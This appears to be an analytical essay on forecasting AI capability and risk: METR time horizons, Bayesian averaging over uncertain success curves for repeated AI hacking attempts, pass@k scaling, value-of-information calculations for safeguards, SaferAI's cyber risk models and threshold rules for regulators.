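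Kwa and Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the one to report, but denied that METR had been calculating the typical one. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task and never calculates an average difficulty for a given length. Barry added that if a model has no separate term for difficulty, the shape of its curve should reflect the variation in difficulty. The worked example supports Barry's point, since a flatter logistic curve with β = 0.7 came close to the average of two steeper ones.

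They also questioned the size of Moss's correction. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's typical 80% horizon was around 110 minutes and his marginal one about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Kwa expected METR's figure to be the lowest of the three, because errors in the human times flatten METR's curve further. Barry's separate Bayesian model also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had mixed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon.

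Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's approach measures the typical horizon, but doubted that it measures the marginal one either. Moss also acknowledged that a proper estimate would require modelling the human times, and that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian's later work supports METR's position. They define the horizon from the success rate averaged over tasks of a given length, and one of their models explicitly averages over difficulty. For the strongest AI systems, that model's fitted curves nearly coincide with those of the simple logistic model, so a tenfold error in the 80% horizon seems unlikely for those systems.

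### Four trends through the same data

The other half of Moss's argument has held up better. Moss fitted four trends to models' abilities over time. In the linear trend, ability rises steadily, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. In the quadratic trend, the rise accelerates. In the power-law trend, it can speed up or slow down, and in the saturating trend, ability levels off. All four fitted the results about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon differed considerably.

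| Trend | Horizon reaches 1 month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
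| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Kwa objected that METR had results going back to 2019 and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the trends to all the data and still found little difference between them. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but it also says that small differences in the data could give such a curve very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

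These forecasts describe progress across successive models, whereas curves A and B describe one system at increasing budgets. The difficulty is similar because in both cases the candidates agree where there are data and diverge beyond them. The forecasts also show why an analyst should average probabilities and not some other feature of the curves. If the analyst gave each of the four trends a weight of one quarter, averaging their dates would not be useful, because one of the dates is almost never. The analyst can easily average the probability that the horizon will have reached one month by the end of 2029, which is close to 1 on three of the trends and close to 0 on the saturating one. The predictive probability is therefore about 75%. It would be about 50% if the saturating trend had a weight of one half instead, and the analyst would have little reason, based on past results, to prefer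 either set of weights.

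## Repeated attempts: why averaging too early gives wrong answers

An attacker whose AI agent fails to break in can run it again. At the prices AISI paid in its hacking study, ten attempts at 100M tokens each would cost around $200. In the example, one such attempt has a 9% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 51%. An analyst who kept only the 9% figure might reason that each attempt fails with probability 91% and calculate the chance of at least one success as 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%.

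The mistake is to treat the ten attempts as unrelated when they all share one unknown curve. If curve A is right, every attempt has a 5% chance, and if curve B is right, every attempt has a 25% chance. The analyst therefore has to work out the result of the whole series on each curve and average only at the end:

1. On curve A, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.95^10 = 59.9%, so at least one succeeds with probability 40.1%.
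2. On curve B, all ten fail with probability 0.75^10 = 5.6%, so at least one succeeds with probability 94.4%.
3. The weighted average is 0.8 × 40.1% + 0.2 × 94.4% = 51%.

The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the curves, which is 1 − Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^k. Averaging too early gives 1 − (1 − Σ wᵢpᵢ)^k instead. The two agree if there is only one attempt or if every curve assigns the same probability. Otherwise the second is always larger, because the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). The graph of a convex function bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the graph. The chance of ten failures, (1 − p)^10, is convex. At *p* = 9%, the line between its values at 5% and 25% is at 49%, the true chance that all ten attempts fail, while the graph is at only 39%.

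The error grows as the curves diverge. At 1M tokens per attempt, where the curves agree, both methods give an 18% chance of a break-in. At 1B tokens, the correct figure is 52%, but early averaging gives 75%. For an attacker with ten attempts, using 1B tokens on each instead of 100M raises the chance of a break-in by only about one percentage point, because the extra tokens achieve nothing if curve A is right, and the attacker was already very likely to get in if curve B is right. An analyst who averaged early would think the attacker gains a lot from the extra tokens.

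### Any success and many successes

Early averaging overstates the chance of any success, but it understates the chance of many.

| Successes in ten attempts | Curve A | Curve B | Averaged at the end | Averaged too early (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 5.6% | 49.0% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 18.8% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 28.2% | 11.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 or 4 | 1.1% | 39.6% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
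| 5 or more | 0.01% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The expected number of successes is 0.9 in both of the last two columns. Expected successes add across attempts even when the attempts are related, so ten attempts at 9% give 0.9. Averaging at the end gives the same result, because the expected number is 0.5 under curve A and 2.5 under curve B, and their average, weighted by the curves' probabilities, is 0.9.

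Whether the error affects the decision depends on how the harm adds up. If every success costs the organisation 100 units, both methods give an expected loss of 90. But if the first intruder copies everything of value and later break-ins do no further damage, the expected loss is 51. An analyst who averaged early would put it at 61 and might pay 55 for a safeguard that is not worth the price.

Harm can also be convex, meaning that each further success does more damage than the one before, perhaps because the organisation's staff and backups are already stretched. If the harm grows with the square of the number of successes, one success causes a loss of 100 units, two cause 400 and three cause 900. The average squared number of successes is 2.2, for an expected loss of about 220 units, but early averaging gives 1.6, or about 163 units. An analyst who averaged early would reject a safeguard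 priced at 200 that the organisation should buy. Early averaging understates the average square by k(k − 1) times the variance of *p* (the average squared distance of the curves' probabilities from their mean), which here is 90 × 0.0064, or about 0.58.

### How one success changes the chance of the next

The table's last two columns differ because the outcome of one attempt is evidence about the others. After a single success, the analyst's weight on curve B rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds rises from 9% to 16%. This happens even if the attacker has learned nothing and the network has not become weaker.

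Howard argues that if a group of nuclear power stations has a low but uncertain probability of failure, the failure of one can greatly increase the probability that an analyst must assign to the failure of a second. Similarly, Howard argues that unless someone is certain a coin is fair, seeing it land heads must raise their probability of heads on the next toss.

After an event occurs once, the probability of another rises by the variance of the uncertain probability divided by its mean, so rare events can produce the largest proportional increases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor design has a 99% chance of being sound, with a yearly failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and a 1% chance of having a flaw that raises the rate to 1 in 1,000. The probability that a given plant fails this year is then about 1 in 50,000. After one plant has failed, the probability for another plant of the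 same design is about 1 in 2,000.

Nuclear analysts also face this problem with ordinary components. They may estimate the failure rate of all pumps of one type from a single set of data, so an estimate that is too low for one pump is too low for all of them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty. It warns that analysts who ignore the correlation will underestimate the average risk and may discard some accident sequences as too rare to matter. The error is in the same direction as in the convex case because a serious accident often requires several components to fail together. The NRC's remedy is to draw one failure rate in each round of a simulation and use it for every pump in the group. Even physically independent pumps can share an uncertain failure rate. The NRC treats this correlation separately from common-cause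 failures, in which a shared cause makes components fail together.

In the example, the correlation between any two attempts is the variance of *p* divided by q(1 − q), where *q* is the mean. That gives 0.0064 / (0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.08. Treating the ten attempts as a smaller number of independent ones overcorrects for this correlation. The statistical formula for that smaller number, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where *c* is the correlation, gives 5.9. But 1 − 0.91^5.9 is about 43%, which is too low. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to check software, explains that the formula describes how precisely the attempts measure an average success rate, whereas the chance that they all fail depends on more than the correlation between pairs.

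### Is this still averaging?

Myers, whose simulated program had a success rate of either 25% or 75%, explains the two calculations with a cave full of urns. In the first case, someone picks a random urn for every draw and puts it back afterwards, so the average probability gives the right distribution of results even over a hundred draws. In the second, they pick one urn at the start and keep using it. The ten attacks are like the second case, because the AI agent does not switch between curves A and B from one attempt to the next.

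Myers compares this to a gambler who has to choose one casino for the whole afternoon. One casino is fair, and the other cheats, but the gambler has forgotten whether it cheats for or against its customers. The average odds may be the same at both, but the afternoon's results could vary more at the second. Myers concludes that people who may have to repeat an action need the full second-order distribution if their utility is nonlinear or if some outcome would be catastrophic. Someone in a comfortable position will tend to avoid the uncertain option because the wider spread of results could ruin them. Someone already in trouble may prefer it because the wider spread could also rescue them. Myers presents these as tendencies that may fail in particular cases. If five break-ins would bankrupt the organisation, it is in the comfortable position, and a system with two possible curves is more than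 fifteen times as dangerous to it as one with a known 9% success rate.

An action can involve repeated trials even when the person wants only one success. Myers's example is someone who keeps throwing a basketball until it goes through the hoop. The same is true of an attacker who will keep trying until they break in once.

Myers says that the second-order distribution "cannot be collapsed" in these cases. A Bayesian can reply that it has already been collapsed in the fourth column of the table. Each figure there is a weighted average over the two curves, as the 9% was, but for an event such as "exactly two of the ten attempts succeed" instead of "this attempt succeeds". If L(r) is the loss from *r* successes and P(r) is the averaged probability of *r* successes, the expected loss is Σ P(r)L(r), which is linear in the probabilities however steeply L(r) rises. Someone with only that column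 could make any decision about the ten attempts, provided they had to make it before the first one. On this view, Cheeseman and Kyburg were right about averaging, and the error is multiplying the single-attempt averages as if the attempts were independent.

The reply is correct, but most of Myers's practical advice still holds. Howard showed that the probability of *r* occurrences in *n* exchangeable trials depends on the first *n* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of *p*, *p*², …, *p*ⁿ. A decision about ten attempts may therefore need ten moments, not just the mean. A board that does not know whether the attacker will try three times or three hundred would need a separate column for each possibility. Giving the board the two success rates and their weights is much easier, because the board can then calculate any column it wants.

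### Success within *k* tries

AI researchers use the same formula to measure how much repeated attempts help. Their metric, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

METR's results for GPT-5 show why the average success rate is a poor guide to success over repeated attempts. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have solved 98% of these tasks at least once in six attempts, but it solved only about two thirds. GPT-5 may be able to solve some of the tasks it always failed, since METR runs each one only six to eight times. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in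 a row.

In 2024, two research groups tested models with thousands of attempts at solving mathematics problems or at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). The negative logarithm of the average rate of success within k attempts fell as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant *b*. This was puzzling because the chance of failing one particular problem k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt, and this shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential pattern on individual problems and traced the power law to the averaging. A few problems have such low success rates that they remain unsolved long after the model has solved the others. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1),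 the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). The jailbreaking results for one model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the power law. Every prompt succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

This suggests a way to forecast pass@k from a small number of attempts: estimate how success rates vary between problems, then average over that distribution. Researchers often use the beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the chance that *k* attempts at a randomly chosen problem all fail is

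Π (β + j)/(α + β + j), for j = 0 to k − 1

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails when the previous *j* have all failed. The factors rise towards 1 because every failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent *b* on synthetic data by fitting a distribution of this general kind. The relative error was about a tenth of that from the usual method, which fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales.

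In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which shares several authors with the first paper, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues found faults in both methods. The straight-line forecasts sometimes exceeded 100%. Schaeffer's group had sorted the estimated success rates into bins before fitting the distribution, which gave too much weight to very hard problems and made forecasts for large *k* too low. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta-binomial model directly to the number of successes on each problem. In this model, each problem's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution, and each attempt succeeds with that probability. They also devoted a larger share of attempts to the hardest problems.

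They tested the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking. The new method came closest across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. In a simulation, they used four attempts at each of 64 problems to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.000017 for the beta-binomial model and 0.030 for the older one, or typical errors of about 0.4 and 17 percentage points. But the simulation favoured their model because they drew the success rates from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution.

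The method also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues say that this excludes agents that learn from feedback on earlier attempts. Many attackers would learn this way, so a forecast from independent attempts could be too low for them.

### How far a forecast can reach

The moments that Howard identified also limit what evaluators can learn from their tests. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that with *n* attempts per task, the pooled counts of successes determine only the first *n* moments of the success rates, which are enough to calculate pass@k for *k* up to *n*. For larger *k*, the forecast generally depends on the shape that the analyst assumes for the distribution of success rates, and adding more tasks does not remove this dependence.

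In the running example, the assumed shape of the distribution matters little at ten attempts but much more at a hundred. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the two curves gives a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, almost the same as the correct 51%. For a hundred attempts, it gives an 8.4% chance that all of them fail, whereas the two curves give 0.5%, because the beta distribution includes some success rates close to zero and the lowest rate in the example is 5%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs a more extreme pair of distributions, both with a mean of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, where enough attempts will eventually solve every task under one but 47% of tasks are impossible under the other.

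Singh and Singh give a simple bound that needs no assumption about the shape. If the probability that all *n* attempts fail is *f*, then the probability that all of a larger number *k* fail is between f^(k/n) and *f*. In the example, *f* is 49% for ten attempts, so the bound for a hundred attempts runs from 0.08% to 49%. Using every moment narrows the bound, but not always by much. Singh and Singh took the records of 10,000 attempts per problem and asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could have inferred about failure after 1,000. The highest failure rate consistent with the data was 1.5 times the lowest for one set of problems and more than 2,600 times the lowest for another.

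The beta-binomial forecasts were reasonable in three of the four cases, at 4.5–29% above the upper end of the estimated range. In the fourth, a set of 127 school mathematics problems, the forecast was at least 85 times too low. The model had solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than a fifth of the time. A smooth distribution fitted mostly to easy problems assigns little probability to such a hard one. Singh and Singh do not reject these models, but they want forecasters to publish, alongside the forecast, the full range that the data allow. This seems especially sensible for dangerous tasks, where the few very hard cases may matter most.

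### Differences between tasks and doubt about the curve

The pass@k studies average over differences between tasks, not over the capability curves an analyst considers possible. As with time horizons, the arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the consequences differ once an attacker has many targets.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have one network and face ten attempts to break into it. In the first case, the analyst knows that 800 networks have a 5% chance of being broken into per attempt and 200 have a 25% chance, but not which are which. The attacker will break into about 510 networks, almost certainly between 460 and 560. In the second case, the networks are all alike, but the analyst is unsure of the AI system's capability curve. There is an 80% chance that the attacker breaks into about 401 networks and a 20% chance that it breaks into about 944. Each organisation faces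 a 51% risk in both cases, and the expected total is the same. But if the country's emergency teams can handle 600 break-ins, they will almost certainly cope in the first case and have a 20% chance of being overwhelmed in the second.

An attacker might also switch to a new target after every attempt. In the first world, ten attempts at ten randomly chosen networks have a 61% chance of at least one success, so averaging early is correct. This is like drawing from a new urn each time. Myers rejected that version because the universe would have to keep changing its probabilities, but it describes this attacker well. In the second world, the chance is still 51% because every attempt depends on the same unknown curve.

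Success rates differ between tasks, so the rate for any single task is uncertain. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a beta distribution to the results on 57 problems, then updates it for each problem by adding that problem's successes to α and its failures to β. Averaging over the updated distribution gives the chance of success in further attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also accounts for the token budget. Its model predicts the success rate of a single attempt at a given budget, then uses a beta distribution to allow for the remaining differences between questions. The researchers fitted this second step on 1,400 questions at six budgets and tested the forecasts on 1,387 others.

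These methods average over tasks but use a single best-fitting value for each parameter of the distribution, so their forecasts are still plug-in probabilities. Attempts may also share unknowns other than the curve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes correlation due to differences between problems from any further correlation between attempts at the same problem. For example, a badly configured tool could make all ten of an attacker's attempts fail, whichever curve is right. The analyst would have to include that possibility before averaging, and it would lower the chance of at least one success even if each attempt still had a 9% chance.

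## Second-order spread and the value of further testing

A successful attack raises the analyst's weight on curve B, but by then the organisation has suffered the loss. It could get the same kind of evidence earlier by running the AI agent against a copy of its own network before deciding on the safeguard. The argument for using only the average depends on the organisation learning nothing more before it acts. If it can test first, the second-order spread matters even for a single attack, because the result may move the average success probability across the point where the best choice changes. With a possible loss of 100 units and a safeguard that costs 10, that point is 10%.

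### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much expected loss falls if the decision-maker can gather evidence first. In a 1966 paper, Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity, and asked how much a decision-maker should pay for the answer. Let C(a, i) be the expected cost of choice *a* if curve *i* is right, including the price of any safeguard. The expected value of perfect information about the curve is then

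minₐ Σᵢ wᵢ C(a, i) − Σᵢ wᵢ minₐ C(a, i)

In the first term, the organisation makes one choice for all the curves. In the second, it hears which curve is right and makes the best choice for that curve. For one attempt at 100M tokens:

1. If the organisation acts now, it declines the safeguard and expects to lose 9 units.
2. If it first learns that curve A is right, it declines the safeguard and expects to lose 5. If it learns that curve B is right, it pays 10 for the safeguard.
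3. The expected cost of learning first is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the information is worth 3 units.

Knowing in advance whether the attack itself would succeed would be worth more. The organisation would then buy the safeguard only in the 9% of cases that required it, at an expected cost of 0.9, so this knowledge would be worth 8.1. No test can provide it, because sampling randomness remains even when the curve is known. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, separate the two quantities for the same reason. In their example of a choice between three protection systems, knowing everything, including the future load on the system, would be worth €2.3 million, but a perfect model would be worth only €0.92 million. They recommend reporting the smaller figure.

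Real tests usually reveal less than the whole curve. If a test gives result *x* with predictive probability P(x), and wᵢ(x) is the weight on curve *i* after that result, the expected value of the sample is

minₐ Σᵢ wᵢ C(a, i) − Σₓ P(x) minₐ Σᵢ wᵢ(x) C(a, i)

Suppose the organisation runs the agent ten times at 100M tokens.

| Successes in the test | Chance of this result | Weight on curve B afterwards | Average success probability afterwards | Best choice |
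|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 0.02 | 5.5% | Decline |
| 1 | 29.0% | 0.13 | 7.6% | Decline |
| 2 | 11.6% | 0.49 | 14.7% | Buy |
| 3 or more | 10.4% | 0.91 | 23.2% | Buy |

The organisation should buy the safeguard after two or more successes, which it will see about 22% of the time. In those cases, going without the safeguard would cost 18.7 units on average, so paying 10 saves 8.7. Multiplying by 22% gives the test a value of about 1.9, which lowers the expected cost from 9 to about 7.1. The averages in the fourth column, weighted by their probabilities, still come to 9%. Before the test, the analyst cannot predict whether the result will raise or lower the average, but knows it may move the average enough to change the decision.

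The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence. The organisation could ignore the result and decline the safeguard as before, at the same average cost of 9, so choosing after the test cannot raise the average cost, and lowers it if some possible result would change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof assumes that the test has no effect on the attack, which would be false if a working exploit leaked from the laboratory. It also assumes a single set of weights, and its conclusion can fail for an analyst who holds several sets at once.

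### When describing the spread is worth nothing

For the system that evaluators had already run thousands of times, with a 9% success rate, the value of perfect information about the curve is zero. The value of ten more runs is also zero, since they could hardly change the estimate.

Both values are also zero for the two-curve system if the safeguard costs 30 units. The spread is as wide as before, and the ten-run test would be just as informative about the curve. But the expected loss is only 25 even if curve B is right, so the organisation should decline the safeguard whatever it learns.

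The value of perfect information therefore depends on the safeguard's price, *c*. At prices between 5 and 9, it is 0.8(c − 5), because an organisation that acts now buys the safeguard and overpays if curve A is right. At prices between 9 and 25, it is 0.2(25 − c), because the organisation declines the safeguard, which is a mistake if curve B is right. At prices below 5 or above 25, it is zero. The value is highest, at 3.2 units, when the price is 9 and the two choices are equally good on average.

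In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (*Interfaces*, 2008), Cox, Brown and Pollock use this kind of result to challenge common advice. They cite documents from the US National Research Council, the Office of Management and Budget and the Environmental Protection Agency. Official guidance tells risk analysts to quantify and display their uncertainty about important inputs, including probabilities, so that decision-makers are fully and honestly informed. Cox and colleagues reply that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value of information and does not improve decisions. They say it is not worth doing when someone must take final action on the information available now.

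They are right about that last condition, provided that the analyst has averaged the probability of each final consequence, such as a given number of break-ins, and not just the probability for a single attempt. A chart of the two curves would not help a board that has to decide today about a single attack. At a price of 30, the chart would not help even if the board had months to run tests.

Much of the argument depends on the decision being final, though. Suppose the organisation faces one attack this year and another next year, and can buy a year's protection for 10 units at the start of each. It should decline this year. If the attack succeeds, the average success rate rises to 16% and the organisation should buy protection for the second year. If the attack fails, the average falls to 8.3% and it should decline again. The chance to reconsider is worth about 0.55 units, even though nobody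 has paid for a test. If the success rate were known to be 9%, reconsidering would be worth nothing. Many decisions about AI are more like this example than like a single irrevocable choice, because developers and defenders can add safeguards after a system's release.

The board needs a description of the two curves to find out whether a test would reduce the expected loss, although the description does not reduce it directly. With only the 9%, the board cannot tell whether ten runs are worth 1.9 units or nothing. The description could therefore be worth as much as the test, less the test's cost. An analyst who has worked out that no affordable test could change the decision can leave the spread out of the report, as Cox and colleagues recommend, but has to examine the spread to know this.

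### SaferAI's cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), published by the nonprofit SaferAI, is one of the most detailed attempts to quantify AI risk. It models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers estimated these factors without AI, with the best AI of the time, and with an AI that could reliably solve all the tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

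For the risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. For the other eight risk models, language models playing the part of experts estimated AI's effect. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from the resulting distributions and multiplied them. For almost every type of attack, the distribution of expected annual loss became wider and flatter as the assumed AI became more capable. The human experts' distribution for ransomware was so skewed that its mean was higher than three quarters of the simulated values.

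In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that all the randomness in the simulation represents uncertainty about the factors, not chance variation in what happens. These distributions therefore show second-order spread in the expected loss, not how much damage a particular year might bring. In the two-curve example, there is a 20% chance that the expected loss is above 20 units, because curve B has a 20% weight, but the chance that the organisation actually loses more than 20 units is 9%. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of actual losses, and that their method probably understates risk where rare catastrophes account for much of the harm.

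To find out which factors contribute most to the uncertainty, they used an index called Borgonovo's delta, after the decision scientist Emanuele Borgonovo. An analyst starts with the distribution of total risk when every input is uncertain, then fixes one input at a possible value and recalculates the distribution. The distance between the two is half the area between their density curves, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Delta is the average of this distance over all the values the input might take:

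δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

*f(y)* is the density of the total risk *y*, and *f(y | Xᵢ)* is its density once the input Xᵢ is known. *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) applies delta to the manufacture of accelerator parts and describes two advantages over the better-known Sobol indices. Delta uses the whole distribution, whereas Sobol indices measure an input's share of the variance, which may not describe a skewed distribution well. Delta also works when inputs are related, but Sobol indices require independent inputs.

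In SaferAI's models, all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use such results to see where new benchmarks would reduce uncertainty the most. The methodology paper recommends experiments with the greatest value of information, which it equates with those that could most increase or decrease the uncertainty around the risk.

### Why a large delta can go with a worthless test

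Changing the uncertainty is different from changing the decision, as a small addition to the example shows. Suppose a successful attack is equally likely to cause a loss of 90 or 110 units, instead of exactly 100. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is then 4.5 or 5.5 if curve A is right, and 22.5 or 27.5 if curve B is right. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends delta to cases like this one, where the quantities take discrete values and have no density curve.

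| Input | Delta | Share of variance | Value of perfect information (safeguard costs 10) | Value of perfect information (safeguard costs 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which curve is right | 0.32 | 98% | 3 | 0 |
| Size of the loss | 0.50 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The size of the loss is the more important input by delta, but learning it would move the expected loss only to 8.1 or 9.9, and the organisation should decline a 10-unit safeguard in both cases. Delta is high because learning the size of the loss always rules out two of the four possible results, which together have a probability of one half. Delta does not depend on how close the remaining results are to the ones ruled out. This is an extreme case, because smooth distributions would overlap and might reverse the ranking. The share of variance gives the better ranking here, but it fails in the last column, where the curve still accounts for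 98% of the variance even though knowing it is worth nothing. Neither index changes when the safeguard's price rises from 10 to 30, because neither calculation uses the price.

Specialists in sensitivity analysis have made this point for decades. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) credits Felli and Hazen with proposing value of information as a way to rank inputs in medical decisions, and Pörn with proposing it for nuclear safety at about the same time. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) notes that an input can strongly affect a model's output without affecting which decision is best. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) similarly criticizes standard importance measures because they do not show whether an event can change the overall decision.

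In Straub and colleagues' example, the strengths of three protection systems are equally uncertain, but learning the strength is worth €459,000 for the cheapest system, €81,000 for the middle one and nothing for the most expensive. The middle system is the best choice on current information, with an expected total cost of €15.84 million. The cheapest would become the best choice if it turned out strong enough. The most expensive costs €17 million before any damage, so no discovery about its strength could make it the best choice.

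SaferAI's choice of index is easier to defend if the decision is still unknown. The models are meant for defenders, evaluators, developers and regulators, who face different decisions with different stakes, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. For a forecaster, an index of uncertainty can also be a value of information. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* that when an analyst's forecasts will be scored for accuracy, the natural measure of an input's importance is its information value under the scoring rule. Straub and colleagues show that the Sobol index equals the relative value of information for someone whose loss grows with the square of the error.

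Someone choosing a safeguard has a different loss. Straub and colleagues show how to calculate the value of information from existing simulation runs by estimating how the expected result of each choice varies with the input. SaferAI could therefore reuse much of its work once someone specified the available safeguards, their prices and how much harm each would prevent. The ranking would then rightly differ between users.

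### Setting the value against the price

The organisation should pay for a test only if its value exceeds its cost. Running an AI agent is cheap compared with a serious break-in. At the average price per token in AISI's hacking study, a 100M-token run would cost around $20. If a successful attack would cost the organisation $1 million and the safeguard $100,000, one unit is $10,000.

| Test runs at 100M tokens | Successes needed to justify the safeguard | Value of the test | Approximate cost of the runs |
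|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $5,500 | $20 |
| 5 | 1 | $13,800 | $100 |
| 10 | 2 | $19,200 | $200 |
| 20 | 3 | $24,200 | $400 |
| 50 | 7 | $28,900 | $1,000 |
| Perfect information | – | $30,000 | – |

Each extra run adds less value than the one before, because the total cannot exceed the value of perfect information. Going from 20 runs to 50 still adds about $4,700 of value for $600. If the costs of a successful attack and the safeguard fall together, the ten-run test is worth its cost as long as a successful attack would cost more than about $10,000. At AISI's highest price per token, that threshold is about $62,000.

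The runs may be the smallest cost of a test. Someone also has to build a realistic copy of the network and check the results, and a test on the wrong network could be misleading. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for an easy challenge to nearly $100 for some of the hardest, and AISI says evaluation is expensive because it needs many tasks and several repeats of each. But many organisations can use the same result. If 1,000 of them had similar networks and faced the same two curves, a ten-run test would be worth about $19 million to them together, which is a good argument for public testing.

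The token budget per run matters as much as the number of runs. At 1M tokens, curves A and B both give a success rate of 2%, so no number of runs could distinguish them and the test has no value. At 10M, the rates are 4% and 10%. A hundred runs at 10M use as many tokens as ten at 100M but are worth slightly more in the example, about 2.2 units instead of 1.9, because the extra runs more than make up for the smaller gap between the curves.

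AISI hopes for methods like this, which would estimate performance in long runs from shorter, cheaper ones. But the calculation assumes that A and B are the only possible curves. If a third curve followed A up to 10M tokens and then rose to 25% at 100M, no number of runs at 10M could distinguish it from A, so the organisation would have to pay for the longer runs.

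## Threshold verdicts: comparing the average or the spread with a limit

Regulators and AI developers often make safety decisions by comparing a capability with a fixed limit instead of adding up expected losses. For example, a regulator might require extra safeguards for any AI system with more than a 10% chance of success at 100M tokens per attempt. A threshold verdict is a ruling on which side of the limit a system lies. The argument for using only the average requires that losses depend on what happens, not on the probability itself. Threshold verdicts don't meet this condition, because a developer whose system is above the limit has to pay for safeguards even if nobody attempts an attack.

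The system in the example has a true success rate of either 5% (curve A) or 25% (curve B), so the regulator doesn't know which side of the 10% limit it is on. The regulator could clear the system if its average success probability is below 10%. The system passes this mean rule because its average is 9%. The regulator could instead clear it only if there is less than a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%. The system fails this exceedance rule because curve B has a weight of 20%. The exceedance rule amounts to requiring the 95th percentile of the success rate to be below the limit, and here the 95th percentile is 25%.

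The well-tested system with a known success rate of 9% passes under both rules. A regulator who receives only the 9% figure can therefore apply the mean rule to either system, but not the exceedance rule.

### Neither rule is always stricter

The exceedance rule is more cautious than the mean rule in this example, but it can also be less cautious. Suppose the evidence gives a 96% chance that a system's success rate is 0.5% and a 4% chance that it is 90%, and the limit is 3%. The system passes under the exceedance rule because the chance of exceeding the limit is 4%. It fails under the mean rule because the average is 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 90% = 4.1%. The exceedance rule ignores how far above the limit the rate might be, so it would give the same verdict if the 90% were 4%.

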